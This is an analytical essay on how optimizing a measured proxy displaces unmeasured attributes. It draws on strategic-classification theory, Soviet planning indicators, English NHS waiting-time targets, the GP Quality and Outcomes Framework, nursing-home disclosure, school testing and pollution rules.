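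For an optimizer of any given ability, some error in the proxy objective does little harm, but the tolerable error shrinks as ability grows. Supporters of this view are hopeful about AI systems that learn their objectives from people, because better learning could reduce the actual error as fast as better optimization reduces the tolerable error. Nobody knows which will shrink faster. The optimistic outcome also requires more to go right, because every valued attribute has to stay tied to one the proxy includes, and optimization can deplete even a single attribute that isn't.

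Evidence that attributes move together usually comes from periods when nobody was trying to separate them. In an ordinary office, careful staff may also be polite, so a survey would show accuracy and courtesy rising together. But a manager under pressure to close claims looks for cases where one comes without the other, and the survey gives little information about how hard those are to find.

### Steering effort through what an evaluator can see

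Someone who wants to protect an unmeasured attribute can also deliberately use its ties to other attributes. *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2018) works out when this is possible. In its model, a person divides a fixed budget of effort among several actions, each of which raises one or more *features*, the things an evaluator can see, such as test scores. The evaluator wants particular actions but can reward only features, which it combines into a single score that the person maximizes.

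In their classroom example, a teacher grades a test and homework. Studying raises both scores, cheating raises only the test score, and copying answers raises only the homework score. Suppose an hour of studying adds 2 points to each score, while an hour of cheating adds 3 to the test and an hour of copying adds 3 to the homework. Matching the results of 10 hours of study would then take 6.7 hours of cheating and 6.7 hours of copying, more than 13 hours in all. A suitable grading scheme can therefore get the student to spend all their time studying. If scores rise in proportion to effort, the scheme works as long as the test counts for between a third and two-thirds of the grade. Outside that range, the student spends all their time either cheating or copying.

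Now suppose cheating and copying each earn 5 points an hour. The student can match the scores from 10 hours of study by spending 4 hours on each, which leaves 2 hours to raise both scores further. No grading scheme that rewards higher scores can then make studying the student's best choice.

The general test is to find the lowest-effort mix of actions that matches the effect of an hour of the desired action on every feature. If that mix takes less than an hour, nobody maximizing a score that rewards higher features will choose the desired action. If it takes a full hour, some score that adds up the features with fixed weights will lead the person to spend their whole effort budget on the desired action. The result of the test doesn't depend on the size of the budget or on how quickly returns diminish, although the weights do. Similar tests apply to combinations of actions, and some combinations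 fail even when each action would pass alone.

The teacher never measures learning, but the student still learns because studying is the only action that raises both scores. In the drain model's terms, the second graded feature makes studying harder to replace. A teacher who graded only the test could not get the student to study, no matter how much the test counted.

This method requires knowing what people can do and how much each action contributes. A service that did the student's homework and supplied the test answers, adding 3 points to both for an hour's effort, would match an hour of study in 40 minutes, and no grading scheme could make studying the better choice. The method also assumes that each extra minute of effort is as hard as the last. If each kind of effort is very easy at first and gets harder the more of it the student does, a few minutes of cheating will be worthwhile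 under any scheme that counts the test at all, so the teacher can make cheating rare but can't eliminate it. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) extends the analysis to cases where the difficulty of effort can change with the amount. It also considers people who want only to be reasonably sure of passing, and people who don't fully know how the evaluator will judge them or which actions affect which features.

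## Soviet planning and the growing list of indicators

Soviet planners had a harder version of the teacher's problem, because they judged thousands of factories on a few figures and each factory's managers knew better than the planners how to raise theirs. Gosplan, the State Planning Committee, drew up national plans from the 1920s onwards, and ministries divided them among *enterprises* such as factories, mines and power suppliers. Some figures in an enterprise's plan were *obligatory indicators*, targets that its superiors set and expected it to meet. Western economists called them success indicators, as Alec Nove did in *The problem of "success indicators" in Soviet industry* (1958).

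Kushnirsky ran a team of economic modellers at a Gosplan research institute in Ukraine before moving to the United States in 1979. In *Soviet Planning* (1982), he describes most planners as well qualified and some as very competent. He thought the principles were at fault, and that if they did not work, "one cannot expect that a sage will do much better than a fool".

### Bonuses, supplies and the ratchet

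Managers and workers earned bonuses for meeting or beating the plan. In *Factory and manager in the USSR* (1957), Joseph Berliner drew on interviews with people who had left the country and saw the directors' large bonuses as the main motive for their behaviour.

An enterprise that ran short of steel could not simply buy more. It had to ask its superiors for materials, and it learned how much it would get only after the plan period had begun. It then had to fit its production to that amount, which changed what its customers received. According to the historical essay *The Responsive Economy*, managers often relied on unofficial middlemen, nicknamed *tolkachi* or "pushers", to get around such obstacles.

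Planners also tended to base next year's target on this year's result, which economists call the *ratchet*. Suppose a factory can make 110 units a year and has a target of 100. It earns a bonus each year it meets its target, and each new target is the previous year's output plus 3%. If it makes 110 units this year, next year's target is 113.3 and it misses that year's bonus. If it makes 100 and then only just meets each new target, the next three targets are 103, 106.1 and 109.3, and it earns the bonus four years in a row.

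Kushnirsky describes a ratchet in the allocation of materials. The organisations above an enterprise could not check its technical documents, so Gosplan approved a materials allowance equal to the previous year's use minus a compulsory reduction. Enterprises responded by keeping their allowances high enough to absorb the next cut.

The ratchet affects omitted attributes because it uses up slack. Once the factory's 10 hidden units are gone, it can achieve a further increase only by cutting back on quality, repairs or something else that the plan leaves out. Planners regarded hiding capacity as a fault, but it may have protected these attributes for a while.

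In the late 1960s, Gosplan tried to find the hidden capacity. Its researchers sent teams to inspect factories and tried to build an index of how demanding each plan was. Kushnirsky's institute did most of this work. He says the inspections were more successful and the search for an index was fruitless from the start.

### The giant nail

The best-known story about Soviet indicators concerns a nail factory. When planners set its target by number, the factory made huge numbers of tiny nails, and when they set it by weight, the factory made a few enormous ones. The enormous nail appears in a cartoon in *Krokodil*, a Soviet satirical magazine. A worker asks who needs such a nail, and the factory boss answers that it doesn't matter because they have fulfilled the plan all at once.

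The cartoon is evidence that readers would recognise the joke and that an official magazine was willing to print it, but not that any factory made such a nail. Berliner's interviews are better evidence because people described a system they had worked in, though those who had left may have remembered it more harshly than those who stayed. János Kornai's *Over-centralization of economic management* (1957) came out of an investigation inside Hungary, which had a similar system. The investigation began because people felt that central direction and its bureaucracy were hindering managers' and workers' initiative. The full study of Hungarian light industry, *Overcentralization in economic administration*, appeared in Oxford in 1959.

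The Soviet premier, Aleksei Kosygin, made a similar complaint in *On Improving Industrial Management* (1965), saying that enterprises often produced low-quality goods that consumers did not want and that went unsold. Because he was arguing for reform, he had a reason to stress the faults of the existing indicators, though not to invent unsold goods.

### What each measure rewarded

A hypothetical pipe mill shows why changing the measure changed the product. The mill can spend a shift making any of four products. Steel costs 85 roubles a tonne, and each product's price covers its materials plus *net output*, the value the mill adds. Net output here is one and a half times the production workers' wages.

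| Output of one shift (illustration) | Tonnes | Metres | Sales value, roubles | Net output, roubles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thick pipe | 10 | 200 | 1,000 | 150 |
| Thin pipe | 4 | 500 | 520 | 180 |
| Pipe with fittings bought from another factory | 3 | 150 | 1,305 | 150 |
| Hand-finished pipe | 3 | 250 | 705 | 450 |

Managers make thick pipe when judged by weight and thin pipe when judged by length. Builders who need the other kind go without, and the thin pipe may be too weak for the job. Planners could set a target for each kind of pipe, but a measure that covers a whole enterprise has to add up different goods. Kushnirsky says this is why only an indicator in money could be used to judge an enterprise's work and determine its bonuses.

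The main monetary indicator before 1965 was the gross value of output. It included unfinished goods, so an enterprise could meet its plan by starting a lot of work and finishing too little of it. Managers understated their unfinished goods when planning and overstated them when reporting results. Kosygin observed that gross value also included goods nobody would buy. The 1965 reform therefore replaced gross value with sales.

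Kosygin expected that an enterprise making poor goods would struggle to sell them and so miss its target. But buyers needed their suppliers in order to meet their own plans, Kushnirsky explains, so they accepted whatever terms the suppliers offered. Managers concentrated on goods that used a lot of materials, energy and bought-in parts, like the pipe with fittings in the table. Machine builders did especially well, because they could beat a target in roubles while making fewer machines than planned. The old indicator had also counted the value of bought-in materials, so this isn't clean evidence against the new one.

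Towards the end of the year, electricity and gas suppliers at risk of missing their sales targets tried to sell other enterprises as much energy as possible, which encouraged waste. Planners stopped using sales as an obligatory indicator for these industries in 1974–75, after the world energy crisis. In other industries, they gradually lengthened the list of products that enterprises had to make in stated quantities.

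The 1965 reform also gave enterprises targets for total profit and for *profitability*, which now meant profit divided by the enterprise's capital. Profit takes costs into account, unlike sales, but planners set most prices, so an old price list could make a product profitable whether or not anyone wanted it. An enterprise could favour the profitable items in its plan and neglect the rest. The most profitable garment enterprises had about four times the profitability of the least profitable, so planners could not apply one bonus rule to them all.

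The reform dropped production cost from the obligatory indicators, on the theory that the pursuit of profit would keep costs down, but costs rose quickly. An enterprise's bonus fund could grow with its sales even when it spent more on materials and wages. Some Gosplan specialists wanted to bring the cost target back, but new products often cost more to make, so the target would have given enterprises a reason to avoid them. Planners foresaw this problem and instead tightened the limits on materials, energy and equipment per unit, because they could set looser limits for new processes.

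A 1979 decree made net output the basis for measuring labour productivity, so that enterprises would no longer benefit from using expensive materials. Accountants could not easily calculate actual net output for each product, so planners set a standard amount, the *normative net output*. It was the sum of production workers' wages, an allowance for the pay of managers and other staff, and a standard profit on costs other than materials. Under this measure, the mill in the table does best with hand-finished pipe because it takes the most labour. The decree capped the number of employees to prevent this, but Kushnirsky pointed out that an enterprise with a fixed workforce could still choose products merely because they required a lot of work. He wrote only about two years after the decree, so this was more a forecast than a finding.

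### The list shrinks and grows back

Kosygin told the Central Committee that enterprises received four labour indicators from above: productivity, staff numbers, average wage and the total wage fund. He proposed keeping only the wage fund, which he said planners couldn't abandon because total wages had to match the supply of things to buy. Enterprises would also answer for sales, the main assortment of goods, profit and profitability, and payments to and from the state budget. They would still have assignments for major investment, new technology and supplies.

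Even at its most permissive, the reform kept targets for the more vital goods alongside sales and profit. Kosygin insisted on these targets because an enterprise could sell plenty without making those goods.

Kushnirsky's figures show how the controls came back.

| What higher authorities controlled | Before the 1965 reform | Late 1960s | 1973 and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Products in the central plan | about 4,000 (1963–64) | about 2,700 (1968–70) | about 4,000 (1981) |
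| Labour indicators | 4 | 1 | wage fund, productivity and, in places, staff numbers |
| Indicators that set the size of the bonus fund | not comparable | usually 2 | 4 from 1973, then 5 |

Labour productivity returned as an obligatory indicator in 1973, and enterprises in Moscow and Leningrad also got limits on staff. From 1976, plans set the share of output that had to be in the highest quality category. During the same five-year plan, planners began to adjust bonuses for missed deliveries.

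The delivery rule was meant to stop enterprises from making up for under-delivery to some customers by over-delivering to others. Suppose an enterprise has contracts worth 100 million roubles. It delivers 15 million more than it promised to some customers and 10 million less to others. Its sales are 105 million, so it has beaten its target. Under the new rule, Gosplan ignored the extra 15 million and counted only 90 million when calculating bonuses.

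The authorities cut bonus funds by 128 million roubles in 1979 under this rule, but total deliveries barely improved. Plans, prices and product ranges had changed so many times during the year that officials struggled to tell which enterprises had broken their contracts.

The 1979 decree named only two indicators for judging enterprises and forming their bonus funds, productivity and the share of high-quality products, but Kushnirsky counts five. Productivity depends on two figures, net output and the number of employees, and the share of high-quality products is the third indicator. Profit is the fourth, because the bonus fund was a percentage of it, and deliveries are the fifth, because enterprises that missed them got a lower percentage. Some industries had others as well. With so many indicators, an enterprise could make up for a bad result on one with a good result on another.

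He describes a cycle behind these changes in which planners introduce an indicator as a remedy, its faults become apparent, specialists write memos, and a few years later a new indicator replaces it. Hewett (1984) noted that new reforms came every five or six years, roughly in time with the next five-year plan, and quoted Gertrude Schroeder's phrase for this, a "treadmill of reforms".

### What fell and what held up

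The Soviet record shows that the drain moved repeatedly, but it doesn't show whether nearly all of it moved each time, as the drain model predicts under a fixed quota. Measuring that would have required good figures for the attributes the plan left out.

The range and quality of goods suffered most visibly. Planners declared the five-year plan of 1971–75 the "period of quality", but Kushnirsky reports that it brought no dramatic improvement. Shoppers would buy food of any quality because it was scarce, but they could refuse bad clothes, which might sit in shops for years before being marked down or written off. The evidence that targets led managers to neglect maintenance is weaker. Managers had an obvious reason to postpone repairs, but Kosygin blamed old equipment on the investment rules, which directed most of the money to new factories and left existing ones without the means to replace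 their machines.

Total output held up better, which fits the theory, since every version of the plan rewarded it. By Western estimates, it grew 3.5 to 5.5% a year in 1966–70, just after the reform cut the number of indicators. The shorter list may not explain this growth, because other Soviet economic reforms also began with a few good years.

Employment held up too, though for a different reason. When some enterprises used their new freedom to employ fewer people at higher wages, party authorities opposed the layoffs. The Central Committee took control of the process, and only a few enterprises had permission to experiment. The party was in effect enforcing a minimum level of employment, regardless of the indicators. Because staff numbers were protected and average wages were tightly controlled, enterprises became reluctant to set themselves high productivity targets, so planners made productivity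 an obligatory indicator in 1973.

Military customers got better goods than civilian ones. The defence ministry posted its own representatives in factories, and they enforced a minimum quality by refusing goods that failed to meet its specifications. Civilian buyers could complain to the State Arbitration Committee, which dealt with thousands of cases of broken contracts every year, but they risked upsetting a supplier they couldn't replace. The armed forces also had priority for scarce materials and skilled workers. If a factory made both tanks and tractors, moving its best workers to the tanks would have improved the tanks at the tractors' expense.

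### Shortage, soft budgets and false reports

Much of this would have happened even with better indicators. During a shortage, buyers accept poor goods because they cannot go elsewhere, whatever measure the seller is trying to raise. Shortage explains why quality was generally low, but not why the faults changed with the measure. It also can't explain why energy suppliers pressed other enterprises to use more than they needed, as sellers do when they are judged only on sales.

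Enterprises also had little reason to economise because the state covered their losses. Kosygin said that the budget covered any shortfall in an enterprise's working capital and that investment came as free grants. Kornai later called this a *soft budget constraint*. The 1965 reform introduced charges for capital to make managers more careful, but successful enterprises could easily afford them and failing ones got help from the budget. By 1970, the country had about 35,000 construction projects under way, roughly three times as many as the economy could build on schedule. A ministry that paid nothing for a new factory had reason to ask for one, whichever indicators its enterprises faced. Soft budgets are probably the better explanation for rising costs and unfinished buildings, while the indicators probably better explain the odd choice of products.

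Managers could also overstate the value of unfinished goods, which let them meet a target without taking anything from quality or repairs. Enterprises also beat targets in roubles without making more goods, because planners assumed lower prices than enterprises would charge, hoping that this would hold prices down. The average price of machine tools rose by 42.5% between 1975 and 1980. From 1967, ministries could change an enterprise's output targets during the year if Gosplan agreed. A manager who could meet the plan on paper or persuade the ministry to lower it had less need to cut the next unprotected attribute, so the leakage rate was probably below one. However, planners then based the following year's targets on unreliable figures.

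## Public-service targets and the duties they left out

In 2001 the English health department began publishing ratings of hospitals, from no stars to three, and it soon rated ambulance services and other local health bodies too. Bevan and Hood (2006), in *What's Measured Is What Matters*, describe this as a regime of "targets and terror" and compare it with Soviet planning. The department set about 50 kinds of target and combined the results of each organisation, or *trust*, into a single rating that depended mostly on a few key targets. Managers of badly rated trusts could lose their jobs, while managers of well-rated trusts got more freedom and could keep some of their surpluses. By the mid-2000s the system covered about 600 trusts.

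Long waits had been a problem in the National Health Service (NHS) for 40 years. Waiting time was an omitted attribute until the government decided to protect it with a maximum wait, which worked much like a floor. The doctors, beds and clinic hours that could shorten waits also served duties that had no target.

### Three ways to meet a target

Suppose head office requires the claims office to decide every claim within a month. The manager can redesign the form so that staff get through claims faster, which is a real improvement. The manager can also have staff enter a later arrival date on overdue claims, which is false reporting and leaves claimants waiting as long as before. Or the manager can move staff hours from checking to deciding claims. Only this last response is displacement, because it takes effort away from another duty.

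Kelman and Friedman (2009), in *Performance Improvement and Performance Dysfunction*, make nearly the same distinction. They call reduced effort on unmeasured duties "effort substitution" and reserve "gaming" for making a measured result look better than it is. Bevan and Hood use "gaming" for both, so their evidence of gaming is often about records rather than neglected patients.

It is hard to tell from the published figures which of these responses occurred. Bevan and Hood list four situations in which a trust can report that it has met its targets. It may have performed well on both its measured and unmeasured duties, or the unmeasured duties may have suffered. It may have met the target as written while defeating its purpose, or it may have missed the target and hidden the failure.

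They also sort duties by how well anyone can measure them. A few measures are "dials" that can be read directly. Most are "tin openers", which give a reason to investigate an organisation but don't establish how well it is performing. Some duties have no usable data. Waiting times seemed to be dials, but most aspects of treatment quality had only tin openers or no usable data. Hospital death rates, for example, were tin openers at best.

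### Ambulances and emergency departments

From 1996, ambulance services had a target of reaching 75% of immediately life-threatening emergencies (category A calls) within eight minutes. In 1999–2000, some services managed only 40%. The department made this a key target for the star ratings in 2002–03, and by the end of that year even the worst service reached nearly 70%. Accident and emergency (A&E) departments had to deal with patients within four hours. The share of patients who stayed longer fell from 23% in 2002 to 5.3% in April to June 2004, although more people were coming.

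Inspectors found evidence that a third of ambulance trusts had "corrected" response times to bring them under eight minutes. The number of calls normally falls unevenly with each later minute of response time, but these records showed a spike at eight minutes and a gap just after it. Services also differed widely in which calls they classed as life-threatening, with some putting fewer than 10% of their emergency calls in category A and others more than 50%.

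Bevan and Hood report a range of other responses, which mix the three types.

| What trusts did | Target | Type of response |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded slow ambulance responses as under eight minutes | Eight-minute response | False reporting |
| Moved trolleys into hallways and called them beds | Admission to a bed within 12 hours | False reporting |
| Kept patients in ambulances outside until A&E could see them in time | Four hours in A&E | False reporting, with displacement of ambulance time |
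| Cancelled operations during the period of measurement | Four hours in A&E | Displacement |
| Drafted in extra staff during the period of measurement | Four hours in A&E | Temporary improvement, or displacement if the staff came from other work |
| Cancelled and delayed follow-up eye appointments | Waiting time for a first appointment | Displacement |

When hospitals keep patients waiting in queued ambulances, the clock starts late, so the recorded wait is shorter than the real one. The ambulance and its crew also cannot answer another call, so a seriously ill person elsewhere may wait longer.

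The clearest case of displacement is a major hospital that met its target for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which no target covered. New and returning patients share the same clinic hours, so more time for new patients meant less for returning ones. Incident forms showed that 25 patients lost their vision over two years because of the cancellations and delays. A parliamentary committee that reported the case in 2003 thought this was probably an underestimate.

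Not all of the gain in A&E was an artefact of the records. In 2004–05 the official figure for patients seen within four hours was 96%, but only 77% of patients surveyed said that this had happened to them. Two years earlier the survey figure had been 69%. Patients' own accounts therefore put performance far below the official level, and they also improved by eight points. (Patients may misjudge their waits, but they had no target to meet.)

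Staff were certainly paying attention to the deadline. The King's Fund, a health policy charity, cites a 2009 analysis in which 66% of patients admitted to a ward from A&E left A&E in the last ten minutes before the deadline, compared with 21% of all A&E patients. This bunching alone doesn't show whether the deadline got people out of A&E sooner or whether staff had stopped hurrying until it was close.

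### Studies that looked for displacement and found little

Bevan and Hood's evidence came mostly from inquiries into particular trusts. They acknowledge that nobody systematically audited the data, and estimates of the share of organisations that gamed range from 7% to 33% in the studies they quote. Cases found through inquiries show that displacement happened somewhere, but not whether patients lost more than they gained overall.

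Propper, Sutton and colleagues studied that question with a natural experiment in *Incentives and Targets in Hospital Care* (2008, final version 2010). Until 1999 the UK government set health policy for both England and Scotland. Afterwards, England cut its maximum wait for planned treatment from 18 months in 2001 to six months at the end of 2005, and punished hospitals that missed it. Scotland kept a 12-month guarantee without publishing hospitals' results or threatening their managers. The researchers compared how England and Scotland changed between the late 1990s and 2000–04.

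| Outcome | Estimated effect in England, relative to Scotland |
|---|---|
| Average wait for planned treatment | 13 days shorter |
| Wait that only one patient in ten exceeded | 55 days shorter |
| Waits of the quickest quarter of patients | about one day longer |
| Planned admissions | 11% more |
| Emergency admissions and length of stay | no significant change |
| Deaths within 30 days, all admissions | 0.33 points lower, on an average of 1.7% |
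| Deaths within 30 days, heart attacks | 2.1 points lower, on an average of 15.8% |

The researchers estimate that the average wait fell by only about four or five days in England and grew by about eight in Scotland, and the 13 days are the difference between these changes. The result therefore depends on the assumption that English waits would also have lengthened without targets. This assumption is reasonable because waits lengthened in Wales and Northern Ireland too.

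A second analysis compared English hospitals. It measured the pressure on each hospital as the share of its waiting patients who would breach the target that quarter unless they were treated. For each extra percentage point, the average hospital admitted about 40 more patients a quarter, removed 14 more from the waiting list and suspended 8 more, which stopped the count of their waiting time. Death rates did not vary with pressure. This suggests that the targets did not displace care in ways that raised deaths, but also that something other than the targets brought down deaths in England.

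Propper and colleagues conclude that the suspensions and removals were probably better management of the lists, or too few to affect patients overall. They concede that their measures were crude and covered only patients whom hospitals treated. The measures therefore miss anyone taken off the list and never treated, and 25 people going blind would not change a death rate. Two of their other tests were also weak. Hospitals have little control over how many emergencies arrive, so a stable number of emergency admissions says little about the care those patients got. Shorter stays, had they appeared, could have meant efficiency or haste.

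Kelman and Friedman studied the four-hour waiting target with data from all 155 hospital trusts in England. They found that waits improved greatly between 2003 and 2006, with no evidence of any harmful side effect that critics had predicted.

A later study found that a waiting-time target reduced deaths, which the target didn't mention. NBER's *The Effect of Wait Time Targets in Emergency Departments* summarises the work, by Jonathan Gruber, Thomas Hoe and George Stoye. From 2004 hospitals had to discharge, admit or transfer 98% of A&E patients within four hours, a threshold later lowered to 95%. Every hospital got the rule at once, which left no comparison group, so the economists estimated its effect from the way departures bunch around the four-hour mark. According to the IFS, costs rose but deaths among the most severely ill patients fell by a large amount. VoxEU adds that the groups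 of patients whose waits fell most had the largest falls in deaths, while groups with larger increases in admissions did not. This suggests that speed itself helped, though the economists caution that the comparison between groups isn't causal.

### Paying family doctors for listed tasks

The star ratings covered trusts. For family doctors, or general practitioners (GPs), the UK introduced the Quality and Outcomes Framework (QOF) in 2004. It tied up to a quarter of their income to 76 clinical indicators and 70 others on organisation and patients' experience. The clinical indicators included measuring the blood pressure of patients with particular conditions and prescribing particular drugs. For most indicators, a practice earned no points until it had done the task for 40% of the relevant patients. It then earned more points up to a ceiling, past which it had no financial reason to do the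 task for more patients. In 2007 a point was worth £125 to a typical practice. Doctors could also exclude patients for whom a task was inappropriate.

The designers had made the list long partly so that doctors would not concentrate on a narrow range of work. In *Effect of financial incentives on incentivised and non-incentivised clinical activities* (2011), Doran, Kontopantelis and colleagues tested whether the work left off the list suffered. They used the records of 653,500 patients at 148 English practices to follow 23 tasks that the scheme paid for and 19 that it didn't. From the trends between 2000 and 2003, they projected how often doctors would have done each task without the scheme, then compared the projections with what happened.

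In the first year, 22 of the 23 paid tasks were above their projected trends, while the unpaid ones as a group were about on trend. By the third year, only 14 of the paid tasks were still above trend, and both groups of unpaid tasks, measuring and prescribing, had fallen below it. The nine unpaid measuring tasks, such as checking the cholesterol of patients with high blood pressure, were 5.6 points below trend as a group, and seven of them were significantly below. Four of the ten unpaid prescribing tasks were also significantly below trend.

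The shortfall in the unpaid tasks is measured against the projection. Doctors did both the paid and the unpaid tasks more often in the third year than in the first. If the projection is right, the displacement was a loss of further improvement in unpaid care. Nobody could check the projection directly, because there were no practices outside the scheme. Doran and colleagues did test their method by using the two earlier years to predict the last year before the scheme, and the errors were small. But six of the paid tasks also ended up below their projections, so part of the shortfall may be a general slowdown after some years of fast progress.

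Ho, Mercer and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of UK Quality and Outcomes Framework pay-for-performance programme on quality*, reviewed 30 studies of the scheme. The typical paid indicator was 6.1 points above its earlier trend one year after payment began, but only 0.7 points above it after three years. Indicators that had never been paid were typically 1.9 points below trend after three years. The review took this last figure from a single paper, whose nine indicators for simple processes and ten for treatments match the nine measuring and ten prescribing tasks of Doran and colleagues, so it should not count as a second finding.

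In the same review, the typical level across 31 indicators was 10.7 points below trend one year after payment stopped and 12.8 points below after three years. The falls were largest for the seven indicators covering tasks that need a separate appointment or special equipment, such as screening the feet of people with diabetes. Those indicators ended up 46 points below trend.

A fall in an indicator after its payment ends could be displacement, since the indicator becomes an omitted attribute again while others still earn money. The scheme dropped many indicators across the UK in 2014 but kept the rest, so doctors could turn to other paid tasks. In 2016, however, Scotland abolished all the payments. Morales, Minchin and colleagues (2023), in *Estimated impact from the withdrawal of primary care financial incentives*, compared 979 Scottish practices with 7,921 in England, where the scheme continued.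 Any fall in Scotland after 2016 cannot come from doctors turning to the remaining paid indicators, because there were none. It would have to come from doctors doing less of the task, or doing it without recording it. Ho and colleagues point out that it is hard for such studies to separate these two explanations, so it remains unclear how much of the original rise was care and how much was record-keeping.

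The scheme paid GPs to check weight, cholesterol and alcohol use in people with serious mental illness, then dropped these payments and later restored them. *Assessing the uptake of incentivised physical health checks* reports that uptake fell immediately when the payments stopped and rose immediately when they resumed. Patients who also had a condition such as diabetes got checks at a high rate, because GPs were already monitoring them closely.

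### Nursing homes after public reporting

In the United States, the Nursing Home Quality Initiative required homes to publish scores on only some aspects of care. Lu (2012), in *Multitasking, Information Disclosure, and Product Quality*, found that after homes began publishing, the reported scores improved and the unreported ones got worse. Families also began to choose homes by the published scores, which gave the homes a reason to improve those scores.

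Lu found no evidence that homes cut the resources they spent on quality. If resources stayed the same while the mix of results changed, the most likely explanation is that staff moved their attention from unpublished kinds of care to published ones. Lu's *How Do Nonprofits Respond to Quality Disclosure?* reports the same pattern in nonprofit homes, so profit-seeking owners were not essential to it.

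False reporting is another possible explanation. *Under pressure* (2019), a study of ratings in the same industry, describes inaccurate self-reporting as a strong possibility but has no direct evidence of it. But inflated records would explain only the rise in published scores, because a home gains nothing by making its unpublished scores look worse.

### Subjects and pupils outside the measure

In schools, targets can shift effort between subjects and between pupils. The No Child Left Behind Act of 2002 made American states test reading and mathematics and judge schools by the share of pupils who reached a proficiency mark. Science, history and art counted for little or nothing in these judgments. Schools that repeatedly fell short faced growing penalties.

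Thomas Dee, Brian Jacob and Nathaniel Schwartz found that the law shifted teaching time towards mathematics and reading. This is evidence that other subjects lost teaching hours, but it doesn't show how much learning pupils lost, since reading practice may also help with history.

A pass mark also makes helping some pupils more useful to the school's results than helping others. Suppose the pass mark is 60, a teacher has 30 spare hours, and each hour of individual help raises a pupil's score by one point. The teacher could get ten pupils who score 57 to pass by giving each of them three hours. Getting one pupil from 30 to 60 would take all 30 hours, and helping a pupil who already scores 85 would add no passes. The class gains 30 points in total however the teacher divides the hours, so the average score would not show which pupils got the help.

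Derek Neal and Diane Schanzenbach found this kind of pattern in Chicago, where scores rose most for pupils in the middle of the range and hardly at all for the weakest. Bevan and Hood describe the same effect in English health targets, where an ambulance service gets no credit for reaching more than 75% of emergencies in time. They report strong allegations that some services met the target by moving depots from rural areas to towns, which would leave rural patients waiting longer.

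### Where displacement appeared and where it did not

Hospitals had more money to spend as the targets came in. Propper and colleagues list this among their explanations for finding no harm, though their results hold up when they control for spending. In the claims office, extra staff would let the manager close more claims without cutting back on checking. *You Don't Always Get What You Want*, from the British health economics research organisation OHE, suggests what happens when hospitals lack spare capacity. Across 161 English trusts, those with shorter average waits had more patients return to hospital within 28 days. OHE's explanation is that most hospitals are close to full, so staff who must keep the queue moving may send some patients home too early. This is a correlation between trusts, and those with shorter waits also had better patient-reported health.

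The multitask model predicts that effort will shift to measured tasks where one small group of people does both measured and unmeasured work, as in the eye clinic, the nursing home and the GP's surgery. A whole hospital has many separate teams, so shortening the queue for hip operations draws little effort away from treating heart attacks. A study that averages over a hospital can therefore miss a shift inside one clinic, and part of the disagreement between Bevan and Hood and their critics arises because they looked in different places.

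Whether the tasks were linked also mattered. Waiting is part of what harms very sick patients, so a rule about waiting time also protected their survival. A new patient's first eye appointment had no such link to another patient's follow-up. The diabetic patients who kept getting their checks benefited from a similar link.

Sanctions changed how hard trusts worked at the targets. *Naming & Shaming* (Besley, Bevan and Burchardi, 2009) compared England with Wales, which had similar policies, organisation and resources before 2001. After that, the main difference was how each country treated hospitals that failed, and English waits fell relative to Welsh ones. At the end of March 2003, 16% of Welsh patients on the list for a first planned admission had waited more than a year, against virtually none in England. There is less evidence on whether heavier sanctions also raise the share of effort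 taken from other duties. The drain model suggests that they can, because each hour taken from those duties earns more, so the manager's own effort counts for less. When even a narrow miss is penalised, a target works like a quota, and a trust just short of it will use almost any means to reach it.

Propper and colleagues suggest another reason for the good results, which the models in earlier sections leave out. Nearly everyone, including hospital staff, agreed that the waits were too long. Some of the extra work may have come from people who were glad to be asked for it, and who used slack or leisure time rather than time needed for other patients' care. The government had also announced the sequence of tighter limits in advance, which gave hospitals time to reorganise and made a quick fix less useful.

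### What officials added afterwards

The usual response to a discovered omission was to add something to the list. In the GP scheme, officials regularly reviewed the indicators, retiring some and adding others, which is how the checks for people with serious mental illness came back. In Tower Hamlets, London, 29 of 36 practices tried to get out of this cycle by replacing the national scheme with a local one that paid for more rounded care. *Opting out of the Quality and Outcomes Framework* (Tzortziou Brown, Hayre and Ford, 2024) found a small but statistically significant fall in these practices' results on the national indicators. The practices were no longer paid for those indicators, so the fall doesn't show whether patients were better or worse off.

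Bevan and Hood thought better checking would help more than adding targets. They wanted regular data audits, in-person inspections, and some uncertainty about exactly what inspectors will measure. To argue for the uncertainty, they use the case of Harold Shipman, a GP who murdered at least 215 patients. An inquiry recommended statistical monitoring of deaths in general practice, which on past records would have identified him in 1988. Bevan and Hood reply that if he had known the threshold, he would probably have kept the number of deaths below it.

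*Government Monitoring of Health Care Quality* reports that US nursing homes responded strongly to the central quality inspection on several core measures, but nearly all of these responses dropped away as soon as the inspection was over. Audits that only make false reporting harder can add to displacement, as stricter enforcement of a floor can in the claims office.

The last star ratings came out in July 2005 (Bevan and Hood, 2006, *Have targets improved performance in the English NHS?*). By then a separate regulator, the Healthcare Commission, was responsible for them. The new system relied on general standards, self-assessment and data the regulator already had, with fewer site visits, and Bevan and Hood feared that it would be easier to game. The four-hour target continued after the ratings ended. The IFS judged that it was working well for patients, at least while hospitals broadly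 met it, and urged care in designing any replacement when NHS England reviewed its clinical targets. It is still the A&E standard in 2026, but English hospitals as a whole have missed the 95% level for years. The GP payments also survive in England, but they make up a smaller part of practices' income than in 2004.

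## Pollution rules and harm that moves to other pollutants, places and times

Researchers have better evidence on displaced pollution than on displaced hospital care. Waiting-time figures don't include follow-up appointments that hospitals cancel to make room for new patients, so researchers still disagree about how much care the English targets displaced. Large American factories, by contrast, must report how many pounds of each listed chemical they release into air, water and land. Satellites can detect haze over a town whether or not ground monitors are running. Pollution rules also often apply in one county or stretch of river and not in the next, so researchers can compare the two.

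For a polluting firm, profit is the proxy objective, clean air and clean water are omitted attributes, and an emission limit sets a minimum level for one of them. Researchers can sometimes calculate the leakage rate in pounds of pollution, but the harm per pound can vary widely with the pollutant and who lives nearby.

### From the chimney to the river

Some equipment moves pollution from the air to the water by design. A wet scrubber sprays water and chemicals through a chimney's exhaust to catch pollutants, which leaves the plant with dirty water to dispose of. *Regulation-Induced Pollution Substitution* (Gibson, 2019) cites a power plant that installed scrubbers after lawsuits over air quality and dumped the liquid into the Allegheny River.

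Under the US Clean Air Act, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) limits the concentration of six common pollutants in the air. If even one monitor in a county records a level above a limit, the EPA usually classes the whole county as violating the standard. The state then has to write a plan that typically includes stricter permits for factories. Similar factories in other counties face much less oversight.

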